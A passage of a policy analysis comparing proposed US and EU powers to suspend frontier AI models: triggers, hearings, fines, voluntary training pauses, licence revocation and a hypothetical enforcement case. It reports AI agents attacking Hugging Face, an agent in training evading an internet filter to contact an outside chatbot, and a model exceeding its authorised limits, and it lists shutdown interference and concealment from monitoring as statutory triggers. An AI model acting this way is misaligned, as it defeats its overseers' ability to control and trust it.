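| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not reported | The judge decides before the model stops | Not reported |
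| EU AI Act | The Commission finds a restriction necessary and appropriate | European Commission | No stated limit | EU courts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, would let the Secretary suspend or restrict training, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgement. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. It could then ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide.

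A developer that asked on the first day would have a decision by day 30, and the order would lapse by day 37 unless a final order replaced it. A developer that waited until day 10 might not have a decision until day 40, and the order would lapse on day 45. If the Secretary took the full 30 days, asking on the first day would shorten the order by only eight days, but a quicker decision could end it weeks earlier. Throughout this period, the developer could bring only constitutional claims in court.

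The Secretary would have to prove the case at the hearing, but could choose who conducted the hearing. A final order would need written findings, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly, without limit, by making a new finding each time. The Secretary would also have to state what would end the order, and answer within 14 days any request to lift it. These rules would have given Anthropic much of what it lacked in June.

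The trigger is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Under a literal reading, a model that carries such a chance today would qualify even if the harm were years away. A court might require more urgency, but the drafters could settle the question by stating that the harm itself must be near.

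This power would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any other attempt. Lori Trahan's office highlights this clause in its summary of the bill. The clause might not prevent a repeat of June, though, because officials could say they were controlling exports over a security concern well short of catastrophe. A court would then have to work out their real reason.

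The AI Kill Switch Act works differently, because something must already have gone wrong. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds of incident:

- interference with an instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from monitoring;
- loss of control.

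The damage threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but a jailbreak that nobody had exploited would not qualify, so the Secretary of Homeland Security could not have used this power against Fable 5 on the facts known in June. Loss of control covers any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which might include a customer-service program that kept granting refunds against its instructions. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so the refund program could not justify a shutdown. Officials would still have wide discretion, because the trigger is broad and the order never expires.

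Anthropic's draft gives officials the least power. According to Baker Botts, they could act only on a danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains that the Commerce Department could not act alone even if it found an imminent risk. No other federal agency would have the power to suspend a model.

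Anthropic lost two models because of a letter, so it has an obvious interest in making officials go to a judge first. But its draft also goes further than disclosure. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that in June the company had published a framework arguing that transparency alone was no longer enough. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

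American judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so going to court first does not have to be slow. It is harder to persuade a judge who has never seen the technical evidence. ARI's blueprint looks like the best compromise. Its emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless a court approved them, so officials could stop a model that was attacking someone, and the company would not have to wait 45 days for a judge.

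The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission may first hold talks with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. This power covers only the European market, so it could not stop a company from training a model in Texas or using it in California. A developer could also leave the European market and keep the rest of its business, which it couldn't do after an American order against its training.

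### What the penalties would cost

In September Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, which OpenAI has not confirmed. If the report is right, the company takes in about $192 million a day. The table compares the American penalties with that figure.

| Daily maximum | What it punishes | Share of daily revenue | Total after a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
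| $1 million | Breach of the FRONTIER Act's reporting or verification duties | 0.5% | $365 million |
| $2 million | Other violations of the AI Kill Switch Act | 1% | $730 million |
| $10 million | Defying a FRONTIER Act emergency order | 5% | $3.65 billion |
| $20 million | Defying a Kill Switch Act order | 10% | $7.3 billion |

The European maximum fine of 3% of a year's turnover would be $2.1 billion for the same company. A fine of $10 million a day would reach that sum after 210 days of defiance, and a fine of $20 million a day would reach it after 105.

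A fine's deterrent effect depends on how much the company would gain by ignoring the order. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by a fifth, or about $38 million a day, and half of that would pay for the computing needed to run it, leaving $19 million. A company that cared only about money would release the model if the fine were $10 million a day, but not if it were $20 million. If the model raised revenue by a quarter, even the $20 million fine would not deter the company.

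These are maximum penalties, and officials might ask for much less. S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill on testing before release, sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, which officials could not negotiate below. The FRONTIER Act's prison terms would probably worry executives more than any of these fines, because executives would have to serve them personally. Courts could also order a company to comply.

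A fixed maximum fine is also a poor fit for companies of different sizes. A company that just met the Kill Switch Act's $500 million revenue threshold would take in about $1.4 million a day, so a $20 million fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company with twice OpenAI's reported revenue, the same fine would be 5% of daily revenue. If the maximum were a share of revenue, as it is in the EU, lawmakers wouldn't have to rewrite the law each time the companies grew.

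### The developers' own pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in the summer and autumn of 2026. After finding that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. This stage of training, which rewards a model for successful actions, stopped for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

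Anthropic halted its outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI paused again in September, this time more broadly. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

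These decisions weaken the claim that a developer cannot stop without wrecking its business. Developers routinely save copies of a model's weights during training, so they can halt a run and resume later from the last copy. They can also stop one dangerous kind of training and continue the rest. As far as the reports show, neither company withdrew a released model from customers during these pauses.

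A government order would be harder on a company than these voluntary pauses were. Both developers chose what to stop and when to resume, and could pause at a convenient time. At the four-month doubling time Anthropic reports, a two-week pause forgoes growth of only about 8% in the length of task that models can complete. Outsiders had to rely on the companies' statements that the work had stopped. The pauses show that a short suspension is practical, but they provide little evidence about whether a company would survive a long one or obey one it thought unjustified.

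### Revocation in practice

After permanently withdrawing a developer's licence, a regulator would have to check that the developer had stopped the licensed work. Training would be the easiest to check, because a data centre keeps records of who uses its chips. But the same chips also run finished models for customers, and an inspector couldn't tell from electricity bills alone which they were doing. The inspector would need the computing logs, and would have to look for work that the developer had moved to a rented data centre or abroad.

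Internal use is much harder to detect, because it needs far fewer chips. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover it, but the bill doesn't specify how officials would check. A complete ban could also backfire if the developer relied on its models to find security holes or monitor its other systems. The regulator might have to permit that work under supervision while stopping all other internal use.

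Customers would need time to switch to another developer if a licence were revoked. Anthropic's users lost Fable 5 overnight in June, but they had relied on it for only a few days and could switch to the company's older models. Revocation would remove the older models too. A hospital that had built its record-keeping around one model would have to test a replacement before trusting it, and a rival might not have enough computing capacity to take on millions of new users at once. The government is also a customer, and selected organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before the public got Fable 5 back. Officials would probably want similar exceptions after a revocation.

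The AI Kill Switch Act covers part of this problem. It would require a developer to tell users about an order as far as practicable, and have the Secretary consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The rules on shutdown could also provide for moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. That helps if the newest model is dangerous, but it doesn't solve the problem if the regulator no longer trusts the company to run any model.

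A developer's model weights would still exist after its licence was revoked. The Kill Switch Act would require a developer that received an order to preserve them, which would keep evidence for investigators and let the company restart if it won an appeal. But the weights would also be worth stealing, and the company might soon be unable to pay its security staff. If it went bankrupt, its creditors would want to sell the weights.

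Britain faced a similar problem with nuclear sites, which remain hazardous after their licences end, so British law keeps the operator responsible until officials are satisfied that no danger remains. An AI law could likewise make the developer pay in advance for secure storage of the model weights, and require the regulator's consent before anyone moved, sold or destroyed them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would partly do this, because they would also bind a company's successors.

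No order could recall weights that the developer had already published. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them. Someone who had downloaded the weights earlier and worked independently of them could keep using the weights. The threat of revocation is therefore most useful before a developer publishes weights, and a regulator that expected trouble would have to forbid publication before it happened.

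### A missed deadline, from report to revocation

Suppose a law requires frontier developers to hold a licence and to protect their model weights to a stated standard by 1 March 2028. One developer takes in $100 million a day. In December 2027, outside testers copy its weights during an interim test that the law requires. The developer reports this within the required 72 hours and pays no fine for an honest report. The regulator asks for a repair plan, with almost three months left before the deadline.

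On 1 March the work is unfinished, and the default consequence takes effect automatically. The developer may not release a new model until it passes the test, and it owes 1% of its daily revenue, or $1 million a day. Its customers keep the models they already have. The regulator refuses the developer's request for three more weeks because the law allows extensions only for companies that have completed most of the work.

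The developer fails a second test at the end of March. From 1 April the regulator forbids it to start any larger training run, limits how many employees can access the weights, and raises the fine to 5% of revenue. By the end of May the developer owes $336 million: $31 million for March and $305 million for April and May. It could still end the restrictions within days by passing the test.

On 1 June an employee reports that the developer has been training a larger model anyway, in a data centre rented through another company. The data centre's records confirm this. The regulator suspends all training and all internal use of the unreleased model at once, and holds a hearing two weeks later. The older models stay on sale. If the developer dismisses the managers responsible and passes the test, the regulator can let it resume a small amount of training under inspection, then the rest.

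Instead, the developer submits a forged test result in September. The regulator now has evidence that it can't trust anything the company reports, and this is a much better reason to revoke the licence than the original delay. The regulator gives notice, holds a formal hearing and revokes the licence on 1 December, nine months after the missed deadline. An administrator runs the older models for another 90 days while customers move elsewhere. The developer can appeal but may not train models in the meantime.

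The FRONTIER Act would give the government only some of the powers it would need to stop a frontier developer. The government could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day if the developer broke the security promises in its own framework, and $10 million a day if it defied an emergency order. But a missed deadline would not by itself justify such an order, and the developer would have no licence that the government could revoke.

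Even in the imagined case, revoking the licence would not secure the weights, which was the purpose of the deadline. They would be no safer on 2 December than in March, so the regulator would have to find someone else to secure them.
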